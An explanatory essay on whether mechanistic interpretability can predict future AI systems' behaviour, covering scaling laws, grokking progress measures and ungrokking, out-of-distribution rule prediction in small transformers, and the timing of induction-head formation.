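# Using interpretability to predict the behavior of future AI systems

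## The claim and what would count as a successful prediction

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Most tests of AI systems give a model questions or tasks and score the results. Interpretability researchers instead look for the internal parts that produced an answer and try to work out how those parts did it. The uses they have in mind include checking a finished model for deception and tracing the cause of an error. Another is predicting what future models will do, which might be possible if researchers knew how current networks work and how those workings change as developers make networks larger.

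The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats the ability to predict a network's behavior as part of understanding it. The journal version also gives practical reasons to want such predictions. Earlier warning of a dangerous capability would give companies more time to prepare safeguards and governments more time to write rules, and better forecasts might reduce disagreement among experts about which risks deserve attention.

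### The claim in Nanda's list

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability might reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The second, "Better prediction of future systems", is that interpretability may help people better understand the principles by which machine-learning systems work and "how they change with scale, analogous to scientific laws". People could then extrapolate from current systems to future ones, much as they already do with scaling laws (explained below).

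Nanda gave the example of induction heads, components that predict B when A comes up again if A was followed by B earlier in the text. Language models acquire these heads in a phase change, a sharp shift within a short stretch of training. Nanda wrote that observing this shows that models "may rapidly gain capabilities during training". The example is much weaker than the claim it illustrates. It shows that sudden gains happen, but a forecaster who knows only that can't predict which ability will arrive next, or when.

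The seventeenth item, "Forecasting discontinuities", is similar to the second and easy to confuse with it. The hope is that understanding a network's internals would let people estimate the likelihood of a sudden jump in a system's capabilities or its alignment (roughly, whether its aims match what its developers intended). The item also mentions detecting a jump during training or before release, which is monitoring and could be valuable even if nobody could forecast anything.

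Nanda described the list as "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts", and later said that he wrote it in one to three hours. A small discussion group he ran rated each argument out of ten, though he warned readers not to take the ratings seriously. The prediction item came seventh of the 19 and the item on discontinuities eleventh. Most of the higher-rated arguments are about using interpretability on a model that is already trained or still in training, such as to find out why it gives misaligned answers or to audit it for deception.

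After some months of thought, one reader commented under the post to endorse the second item, "or something close to it", above all the others, which was stronger support than the group had given it. Unlike Nanda, the commenter wanted interpretability to settle disputes between theories of how AIs generalize and form values, for example whether a network ends up with a single objective that it pursues everywhere or with several objectives that different contexts activate. A secondary aim was to learn how individual rewards during training shape a network's thinking. On this reading, people would use interpretability to decide which theory to believe and then use that theory to make predictions, so interpretability itself would not need to produce a dated forecast.

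*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) names the second item among its main targets, arguing that interpretability has mostly explained things after the fact. In a later review of his own post, Nanda said that he largely agreed with two replies to that criticism. He also said that he went back and forth on how much it helps to think about theories of impact day to day, compared with just doing good science. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can check empirically on today's models. General principles like those he described in 2022 would probably have come from the more ambitious program, if they came at all.

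### Some working parts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Training changes the parameters little by little so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

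Training loss measures how badly the model is doing. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. The training loss is the average of these per-token losses.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block that processes each position separately. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Researchers test whether a part matters through ablation, which means disabling the part, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and observing what changes.

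In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads to steer an agent across a grid toward a goal square while obstacles moved at random. The tokens represented the state of the grid and the agent's target score. When Bloom replaced the output of one head with its average value, an agent aiming for a high score began to walk into obstacles. When he ablated the other head, an agent aiming for the lowest score, which normally stays out of the goal, entered it from above. These results allowed Bloom to infer each head's function.

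That leaves scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that developers have already trained, that relates a model's loss to its size or to the amount of data or computing power that went into it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters reach losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56. Each tenfold increase in size has multiplied the loss by 0.8. Writing N for the number of parameters, the pattern is

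$$L(N) = 4.00 \times \left(\frac{N}{10^7}\right)^{-0.097}$$

and for a model with 10 billion parameters it gives a loss of about 2.05. Developers have that number before they spend anything on training the larger model. In terms of probability, the smallest model typically gives the correct token about one chance in 55, and the formula predicts about one chance in 8 for the largest.

A scaling law is a behavior-only forecast, meaning one that uses a model's outputs, scores or training settings and nothing about its mechanisms. It predicts an average over all sorts of text, and a loss of 2.05 is not enough to determine whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers or mislead a user. Knowledge of mechanisms might fill that gap, but Nanda's analogy also sets a high standard, because scaling laws give numerical predictions about models that do not exist yet.

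### Three things to predict

"Prediction of future systems" covers several different questions, and evidence on one of them may have no bearing on the others.

A prediction can be about when an ability will appear during training. To make one, the researcher follows a single network through its checkpoints. Sudden changes are the hard cases. In grokking, for example, a network that has only memorized its training examples starts solving new ones late in training. If the test score stays flat and then jumps, a useful forecast has to come before the jump. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests matching particular drops in training loss to gains in ability, looking for a general order in which abilities emerge, and linking the emergence of an ability to specific properties of the training data.

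Any law of the kind Nanda had in mind depends on whether larger models use the same mechanisms as smaller ones. If a model with 1 billion parameters and a model with 10 billion do arithmetic with unrelated circuits, careful study of the smaller one reveals little about the larger. In a discussion with readers, Bloom saw no strong reason to expect larger models to divide labor as cleanly as his two heads did. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the vast majority of research has dealt with three families of models, one for images and two for text, while future systems may have other architectures. *Open Problems* also distinguishes between a method carrying over to a new family, which means the same tool gives readable results there, and a conclusion carrying over, which requires the tool to find the same mechanism. The universality hypothesis, which holds that different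 networks learn similar features and circuits, remains unsettled.

The remaining question is how a trained model will act in untested conditions. The new condition may be further training or an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input missing from the training data or from the data researchers used to study the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work that traced a model's outputs to individual training examples and used the result to predict that the model would perform poorly when the order of certain phrases was reversed. It also cites Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) improves abilities mainly by strengthening circuits the model already has. If that holds generally, inspecting a model beforehand could show which abilities fine-tuning is likely to bring out. One obstacle is that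 most current methods explain the prediction of a single token, while the abilities people worry about usually unfold over many steps.

Sharkey and colleagues classify predictions differently. Section 3.3 of their paper covers predicting how a system will behave in new situations and predicting what capabilities it will come to have. They include capabilities that clever prompting or fine-tuning could draw out of an existing model. Predicting those arguably has more in common with predicting behavior on new inputs, since in both cases the researcher can inspect the trained network, whereas someone forecasting the course of training has to work from an unfinished one. Section 3.6 separately discusses whether findings carry over between models, as part of widening the range of systems that the field studies. In forecasting, that question belongs with the other two, because anyone who extrapolates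 from today's models to tomorrow's is already assuming that findings carry over.

### Three tests for the evidence

A great many interpretability results look like predictions in hindsight. Three tests help to sort them.

**Was the prediction prospective?** A prospective prediction is one stated before anyone knew the outcome. A large network has so many internal quantities that a researcher who already knows when an ability appeared can usually find one that rose just beforehand. Bloom's grid experiment gives a small example of the problem with hindsight. He coded the goal square as 8 and obstacles as 6, so an obstacle's value was three quarters of the goal's, and early versions of the agent avoided the goal. A reader later said they thought they had weakly predicted this when they read about the coding. They may have, but without a record this cannot count for much. TurnTrout's *Predictions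 for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* describes a team that did write down its predictions while studying a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Each member recorded predictions individually throughout the project to see which results they had really anticipated and which surprised them.

**Did the prediction concern a model that nobody had yet trained or studied?** The maze predictions were about a network that already existed. Such predictions can usefully show that researchers understand that network, but the claim in Nanda's list is about future models. Much of the field does not directly aim to predict those. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda described the core of the work as understanding a single finished checkpoint, with insight into training following from that. A prediction about an existing model that the forecaster has never examined is a reasonable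 middle case, because it is easier to arrange than a new training run and still shows whether a finding holds for another model.

One test of a prediction based on interpretability is whether it is more accurate than a forecast based on behavior alone. Suppose two forecasters want to predict how often a model with 10 billion parameters will solve a certain kind of puzzle. One has only the scores of three smaller models, extends the trend and predicts 40 percent. The other has the same scores but has also studied the circuits that the smaller models use, and predicts 70 percent. If the true figure is 68 percent, and results like this recur, knowledge of the circuits has improved the forecast. If both had predicted 70 percent, the circuits might still explain how the model solves the puzzle, but they wouldn't have improved the forecast.

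Researchers often don't compare interpretability methods with baselines that involve no interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports complaints about this omission and about the field judging its tools only against each other. It also concedes that, as of 2025, interpretability methods did not outperform methods that treat the model as a black box. It argues that a method that performs about as well can still be worth having, because it may improve with further research or offer some other advantage when used alongside a black-box method. This is a fair reason to continue the research, but a claim that interpretability already improves prediction needs support from a direct comparison with black-box methods.

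## Controlled experiments on small networks

Small networks are well suited to testing predictions because researchers can train hundreds of copies, check every possible input and examine how the trained network works internally. In the best-studied case, the network does a kind of addition.

### Grokking

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) and tested it on the rest.

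The network soon got every training pair right but nearly every unseen pair wrong. After about 10,000 epochs, with no new data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100 percent. Power and colleagues first reported this effect, called grokking, in 2022.

Grokking depends on training conditions such as weight decay and scarce data. Weight decay steadily shrinks the network's parameters during training, so they stay large only where large values help reduce the training loss. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks never grokked. When the clock had 401 positions, 30 percent of the pairs made a much larger training set, and the network learned the general solution straight away.

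Grokking is hard to forecast because the usual measurements give no warning of it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never generalize.

### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda told the podcast AXRP that he stared at the finished network's parameters for a week and a half before he saw what it was doing. It turns each number into a rotation and adds the rotations:

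1. The first layer converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. The frequency $w$ equals $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so $a$ becomes a turn of $ak/113$ of a circle.
2. The middle of the network combines the two turns, using the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and its counterpart for the sine. Complete turns cancel out, which takes care of the wrapping around.
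3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output layer turns back by $c$, which gives a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step makes the answer stand out. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37. With $k = 1$ alone, 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they called its key frequencies. If those five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

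Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output increased the loss a lot, while removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 percent.

### Measuring progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, numbers computed from a network's internals that track a mechanism as it forms. *Restricted loss* is the loss after keeping only a constant and the key-frequency terms in the output. It is low when the rotation algorithm alone can do the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can answer those pairs from memory.

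| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general algorithm was thus growing for about 8,000 epochs before the test score rose. Nanda explained on AXRP that, during that time, the memorized material added enough noise on unseen pairs to drown out the correct answer. The score jumped when weight decay removed the memorized material.

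Nobody could have tracked restricted loss during that first run, because computing it requires the five key frequencies, which came from the finished network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to checkpoints saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would occur.

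Predicting a second run is more promising, though the five frequencies from the first run can't be reused. Five networks trained on a 109-position clock learned five different sets of frequencies, one using 6, 7, 22 and 25 and another 29, 37, 38 and 49. But every network that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and that generalized used some version of the same algorithm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, therefore used a measure that adds up the contributions of all 56 possible frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the key ones beforehand. In one randomly chosen run, the network had memorized its training data by step 200. By step 1,500 the rotation algorithm was contributing more to the correct answer than memorization was, and the loss on unseen pairs started to fall around step 3,500. Someone monitoring that run would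 have had roughly 2,000 steps' notice. Varma and colleagues cautioned that the measure tends to overstate the general circuit, and they used it to develop a theory, not to give warnings during training.

Other approaches to timing don't require understanding the network's algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that the curvature of the loss around the network's path through training began to change 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, used only the training settings to prove bounds on how long the delay lasts. Their proof covers ridge regression, a simple linear model with a penalty on large parameters, but in their experiments the bounds also described grokking in nonlinear networks. This behavior-only forecast of timing is more exact than any the rotation algorithm has yielded.

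### A theory that predicted new behavior

Varma and colleagues argue that a network that already answers every training example correctly can still change its method because some circuits are more efficient than others. A more efficient circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, so training gradually shifts the network toward the more efficient circuit. Memorizing requires larger parameters with each extra example, whereas a general solution requires the same size however many examples there are. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

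As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that memorizing costs 0.05 units per example and the general solution costs a flat 100. They cross where

$$0.05 \times D = 100, \quad \text{so} \quad D = 2{,}000.$$

With 4,000 examples, memorizing carries a penalty of 200, and the network will eventually switch to generalizing. With 1,000, the penalty is only 50, which is too low to make it switch. The delay in grokking occurs because the network learns the memorizing circuit faster than the generalizing one, even though memorizing carries the higher penalty on a large dataset.

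Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this and tested them, mainly on the 113-position clock.

The first concerned parameter size. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized, and others on large datasets to get networks that used only the general solution, checking that over 95 percent of the output came from the rotation algorithm. To produce equally strong outputs, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not, although results varied a good deal with the random starting point.

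The second prediction, "ungrokking", was that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if training continues on a subset below the critical size, because memorizing then becomes more efficient than generalizing. This change should be abrupt as the subset shrinks. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on subsets of 390 to 1,494. With the smaller subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100 percent to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Some networks with 800 to 1,000 pairs ended at about 70 percent accuracy on the remaining pairs.

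Third, the strength of weight decay should not affect the subset size at which ungrokking sets in, because it changes the penalty on both circuits alike. When Varma and colleagues plotted final accuracy against subset size, the curves for different strengths lay almost on top of each other. They repeated the ungrokking experiment on nine other tasks and found the same result in most of them.

The last prediction, "semi-grokking", was a late rise to middling accuracy in networks trained on datasets near the critical size, where neither circuit has much of an advantage. The theory allowed for this but did not require it, since one circuit might have dominated. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six clearly ended this way, and the example they showed settled at 83 percent accuracy. This is the weakest of the four results, because there were so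 few such runs even though the range was chosen to make them likely.

The theory has gaps. It relies on weight decay, but other researchers have seen grokking without it, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives when that happens in a simple statistical model. The critical size also varied. A network that started from scratch needed around 2,000 pairs to reach 70 percent, while ungrokking networks kept that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that the concept of a critical size was "oversimplified".

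### Does interpretability only explain after the fact?

Charbel-Raphaël made this complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023, a month before that work appeared. His example was grokking, which researchers saw before they looked inside the network. He asked whether there were any counterexamples.

Varma and colleagues looked for ungrokking because their theory implied it, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before. The theory drew on interpretability work by Nanda and colleagues, who had already identified the general circuit and shown that it keeps growing long after the network has memorized its data.

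Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks forget old skills when they train on something new ("catastrophic forgetting"), but this is only a weak reason to find ungrokking unsurprising. Such forgetting usually involves new examples, whereas Varma and colleagues only removed examples. Catastrophic forgetting also gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold that stays the same when weight decay changes. The more serious reservation is that the predictions and results came out in the same paper, so readers have to trust its account of which came first.

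Even so, this meets Charbel-Raphaël's challenge only as he worded it. His section was about predicting *future systems*, and ungrokking happens in the same tiny transformer that researchers had already analyzed. The grokking experiments don't contradict his later review of the post, in which he wrote that, to his knowledge, interpretability still hadn't reliably predicted future systems.

### Predicting how a network will treat new data

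In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead asked which of many networks that behave identically on familiar data will behave differently on new data.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every valid string satisfied both and every invalid string broke both. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy.

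Li and colleagues then tested the networks on out-of-distribution strings such as `))((`, which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Eighteen others relied only on the first symbol, a shortcut that none of them used on familiar data.

To predict these differences from familiar data alone, Li and colleagues examined which positions each attention head attended to at the end of a string. Some heads distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing than opening parentheses from positions where it did not. The researchers predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if it had a head that did this reliably.

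They scored the predictions on held-out networks. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they made a behavior-only forecast from the training settings (number of layers, number of heads and strength of weight decay).

| Basis of the prediction | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, unseen settings |
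|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Settings predict better than attention patterns when the forecaster has already seen networks with the same settings. But when the combination of depth and weight decay is new, the settings are almost useless, while the attention patterns still help. A future system is more like a new combination, so this is the most encouraging comparison in the controlled experiments. The evidence is limited, because it covers only six combinations and the behavior-only forecast was a simple regression. The general statistics, which include how spread out the attention is, did slightly better than the rule derived from understanding the task.

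### Signs and causes

Many of these heads are a sign that a network follows the nesting rule but do not carry out the rule themselves. Li and colleagues made every head in each network attend equally to all earlier positions. This weakened the nesting behavior in networks where a head had picked out the offending parentheses in the new strings. Other networks had heads that picked out the non-offending positions. These heads were about as good a sign of the nesting rule, but flattening their attention made the networks follow the rule more closely, which means the heads had been suppressing it.

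Li and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. The ablation results give some support to the second idea. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effect on them was only weakly correlated with its effect on new strings.

A forecaster can use a sign without knowing what it does, but anyone who wants to change the behavior needs to know the cause. Removing these heads would have had the opposite of the intended effect. Signs are also riskier to extrapolate than causes, because a side effect of learning a rule in one family of networks might not appear when another family learns the same rule. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that causal features predicted errors better than non-causal ones, so the parentheses result is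 no reason to ignore causes.

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with 79 somewhat larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that learned the grammatical rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while one that learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Again the training examples fit both rules. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the grammatical rule with a score of 0.76. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so nobody could have told them apart by their training settings. Ablating the heads changed almost nothing, so the heads indicate the rule but neither support nor suppress it.

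### From small networks to large ones

Li and colleagues could measure accuracy on held-out networks because they had hundreds of networks and had designed the task so that they could tell which rule each one had learned. They acknowledge that real-world models may meet neither condition. A company that trains one very large model doesn't have hundreds of similar networks to learn from or a list of the rules the model might have learned.

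Grokking may also be rare outside this kind of experiment. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it on other kinds of data only by starting the network with much larger parameters than usual. Barez and colleagues note that language models train with different amounts of data, weight decay and repetition, and that no study has shown that the numerical findings hold in large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Varma and colleagues also expect a qualitative difference. The sharp transitions in their experiments depend on having one efficient general solution, one inefficient memorizing solution and nothing in between, while a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns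 them.

Sudden learning can also occur without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with a constant supply of new examples, there was no gap between training and test performance, but the network still learned the digits of the answer in separate jumps. They thought it relatively plausible that understanding small models could help researchers develop progress measures for parts of larger ones, citing work on induction heads in language models as a precedent.

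## Language models observed during training and across sizes

Induction heads, the example in Nanda's list, are a good test of whether knowing a mechanism improves a forecast, because researchers have watched them form in dozens of language models.

### How an induction circuit works

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and together they form an induction circuit. Suppose a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is again "Mrs" (treating each word as one token).

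1. The earlier head, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about it forward. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. The induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with this stored information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "Dursley" and attends there.
3. It copies "Dursley" to the output, which makes that word more likely to come next.

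The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in nonsense, so researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice. They then measure how strongly each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. This is called the prefix-matching score. The induction head needs the output of the previous-token head, so an ordinary transformer must have at least two layers to form the circuit.

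### The phase change

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 language models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using what came earlier in the same text, with a simple score:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_{500}$ is the average loss on the 500th token of a text and $L_{50}$ is the average loss on the 50th. If the extra text lowers the model's loss, the score is negative.

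Early in training, the gap between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 was below 0.15, but it then widened abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. At that gap, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final gap was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in the 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues write in their main argument that the gap widened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, but their details on the small models put the change at about 1 to 3 billion.

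Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. A one-layer model showed no bump, formed no induction heads and had little in-context learning. The phase change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models were more likely to get "Potter" wrong afterward than before the change.

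Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. In small attention-only models, ablating these heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational. They acknowledged that other mechanisms requiring two layers might form at the same time.

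They also tested the idea by changing the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector for each earlier token, called its key. In the "smeared key" design, each head can blend a token's key with that of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training adjusts $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blending replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough to form induction heads. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change and two-layer models might go through it sooner, and the experiments showed both.

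### Had behavior already revealed the jump?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objected that researchers had found the sudden gain through behavioral measurements. They could see it by recording the loss and asking a model to copy a random series of tokens. In his view, interpretability added only the finding that the gain occurs when induction heads appear, and this finding does not help anyone extrapolate to future systems.

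He is right about the discovery, because the loss and the in-context learning score come from a model's outputs, and someone who never looked inside would have seen the same jump. Observing the heads would not have given useful warning either, since they formed in the same window as the jump.

The smeared-key result is a better answer to him. Behavioral curves show that one-layer models fail to improve, but not which change to the architecture would fix that. Olsson and colleagues inferred the change from the mechanism, and their prediction held for a new kind of model. It is still only a modest success as a forecast, because the models had one or two layers, the prediction appeared in the same paper as the result, and it concerned the effect of a deliberate change rather than the behavior of ordinary larger models.

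### Why the change is sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on an artificial task. Each input showed two labeled images and then one of the images again, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. At first the networks guessed between the two labels shown and were right half the time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent.

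Several heads learned to do the task, and their contributions were additive. A trained network scored about 98 percent with only the strongest head left on, and about the same with only that head switched off.

Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a sharp change can come from many heads developing gradually. But the jump also occurred when Singh and colleagues left only one head in a network's second layer, so the gradual development of many heads can't fully explain it. Singh and colleagues traced the jump to three parts of the circuit: passing on the previous token, matching it and copying the label. They held some parts fixed in working order throughout training and let the network learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly when the network had only one part to learn, but plateaued and then dropped suddenly when it had to learn all three together.

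Multiplication roughly illustrates why. If the circuit's strength is the product of the strengths of its three parts, then (with invented figures) parts at 0.3 each give only 0.027, while parts at 0.9 each give 0.73. Steady progress in each part adds little to the circuit's strength until all three are fairly strong.

Adding more kinds of image slowed only the matching part of the circuit, and adding more labels slowed only the copying part. Either change delayed the jump. A single part learns much faster than the full circuit, so Singh and colleagues suggested that researchers could estimate how new data would shift the jump without a full training run. They had tried this only on their artificial task.

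Induction heads may also matter less than they first seemed for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that a different set of heads, "function vector heads", perform few-shot learning. This is compatible with the 2022 results, because Olsson and colleagues measured a broader quantity, how loss falls over a long text. But a forecaster who took the appearance of induction heads as the sign that few-shot learning had arrived would have been wrong. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanisms behind their score might change after the phase change even if the score stayed constant.

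### A formula for the timing

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether they could predict the moment when induction heads form before training starts. They fitted this formula for the number of updates (adjustments of the parameters) that it takes:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37} \times C^{0.62}}$$

The batch size $B$ is the number of text sequences the model processes per update, and the context size $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. For $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$,

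$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800.$$

Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. In three runs with these settings and different random seeds, the heads began to form after roughly 3,200 updates on average. Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of updates by about 23 percent but raises the predicted number of tokens by about 55 percent.

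Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens equals updates times batch size times context size, so batch size and context size appear on both sides of the comparison. In a stricter test, the formula predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit. It still did well, explaining between 77 and 93 percent of the variation.

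Model size had no detectable effect. This is encouraging for extrapolating from small models to large ones, but the evidence is more limited above 350 million parameters, where all the models came from the Pythia family and had the same batch size and context size.

The formula's inputs are all training settings, so it is a behavior-only forecast of an internal event. Choosing the event didn't require interpretability either, because the same kind of formula predicted held-out models about as well when Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to the models' accuracy at completing repeated sequences.

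Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on generated text, varying how often tokens were repeated and how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 percent. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With ordinary text, the heads never formed in models that saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time.

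### Checking the formula against Pythia

The Pythia models are useful for such checks because their developers released many early checkpoints. The models were trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, for which the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. But *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that induction heads emerged in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens.

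Different definitions probably explain part of this gap. Aoyama and colleagues date emergence from the first bend in the prefix-matching curve of a model's best head, where the score begins to rise. Tigges and colleagues sum the scores of all heads within the circuit for a particular task, so their curve becomes prominent once the behavior is well established. The spacing of checkpoints also matters. Pythia has one at update 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and the next at update 1,000 (2.1 billion), so heads that started to form at update 390 and grew strong after update 512 would show up clearly only at 2.1 billion tokens.

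But the formula may also predict too early a start for these models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found that previous-token heads in Pythia models typically appeared between updates 512 and 2,000. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so a start at update 390 looks too early, although Trott used ordinary sentences and a different measure. The formula also looks early for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. Each update covered about a million tokens in sequences of 8,192, for which the formula predicts a start at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion. Those sequences are longer than any used in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads by making the right earlier token harder to find. Settling the question would require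 applying one definition to all these models.

### When internal changes come first

Induction heads form only slightly before the behavior they support, if they form first at all. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy on repeated sequences rose a little after the heads formed. But accuracy counts only the model's top prediction. The correct token rose in the model's ranking at about the same time as the heads formed, so a finer measure of behavior would have removed most of the delay.

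Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which an internal change more clearly came before an improvement in performance. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to fill in hidden words. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations between words emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, and scores on a grammar test improved only afterward. Suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement, which suggests that the pattern helps cause it. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn facts. The models formed the attention circuits that retrieve facts while their performance was flat, and then improved rapidly.

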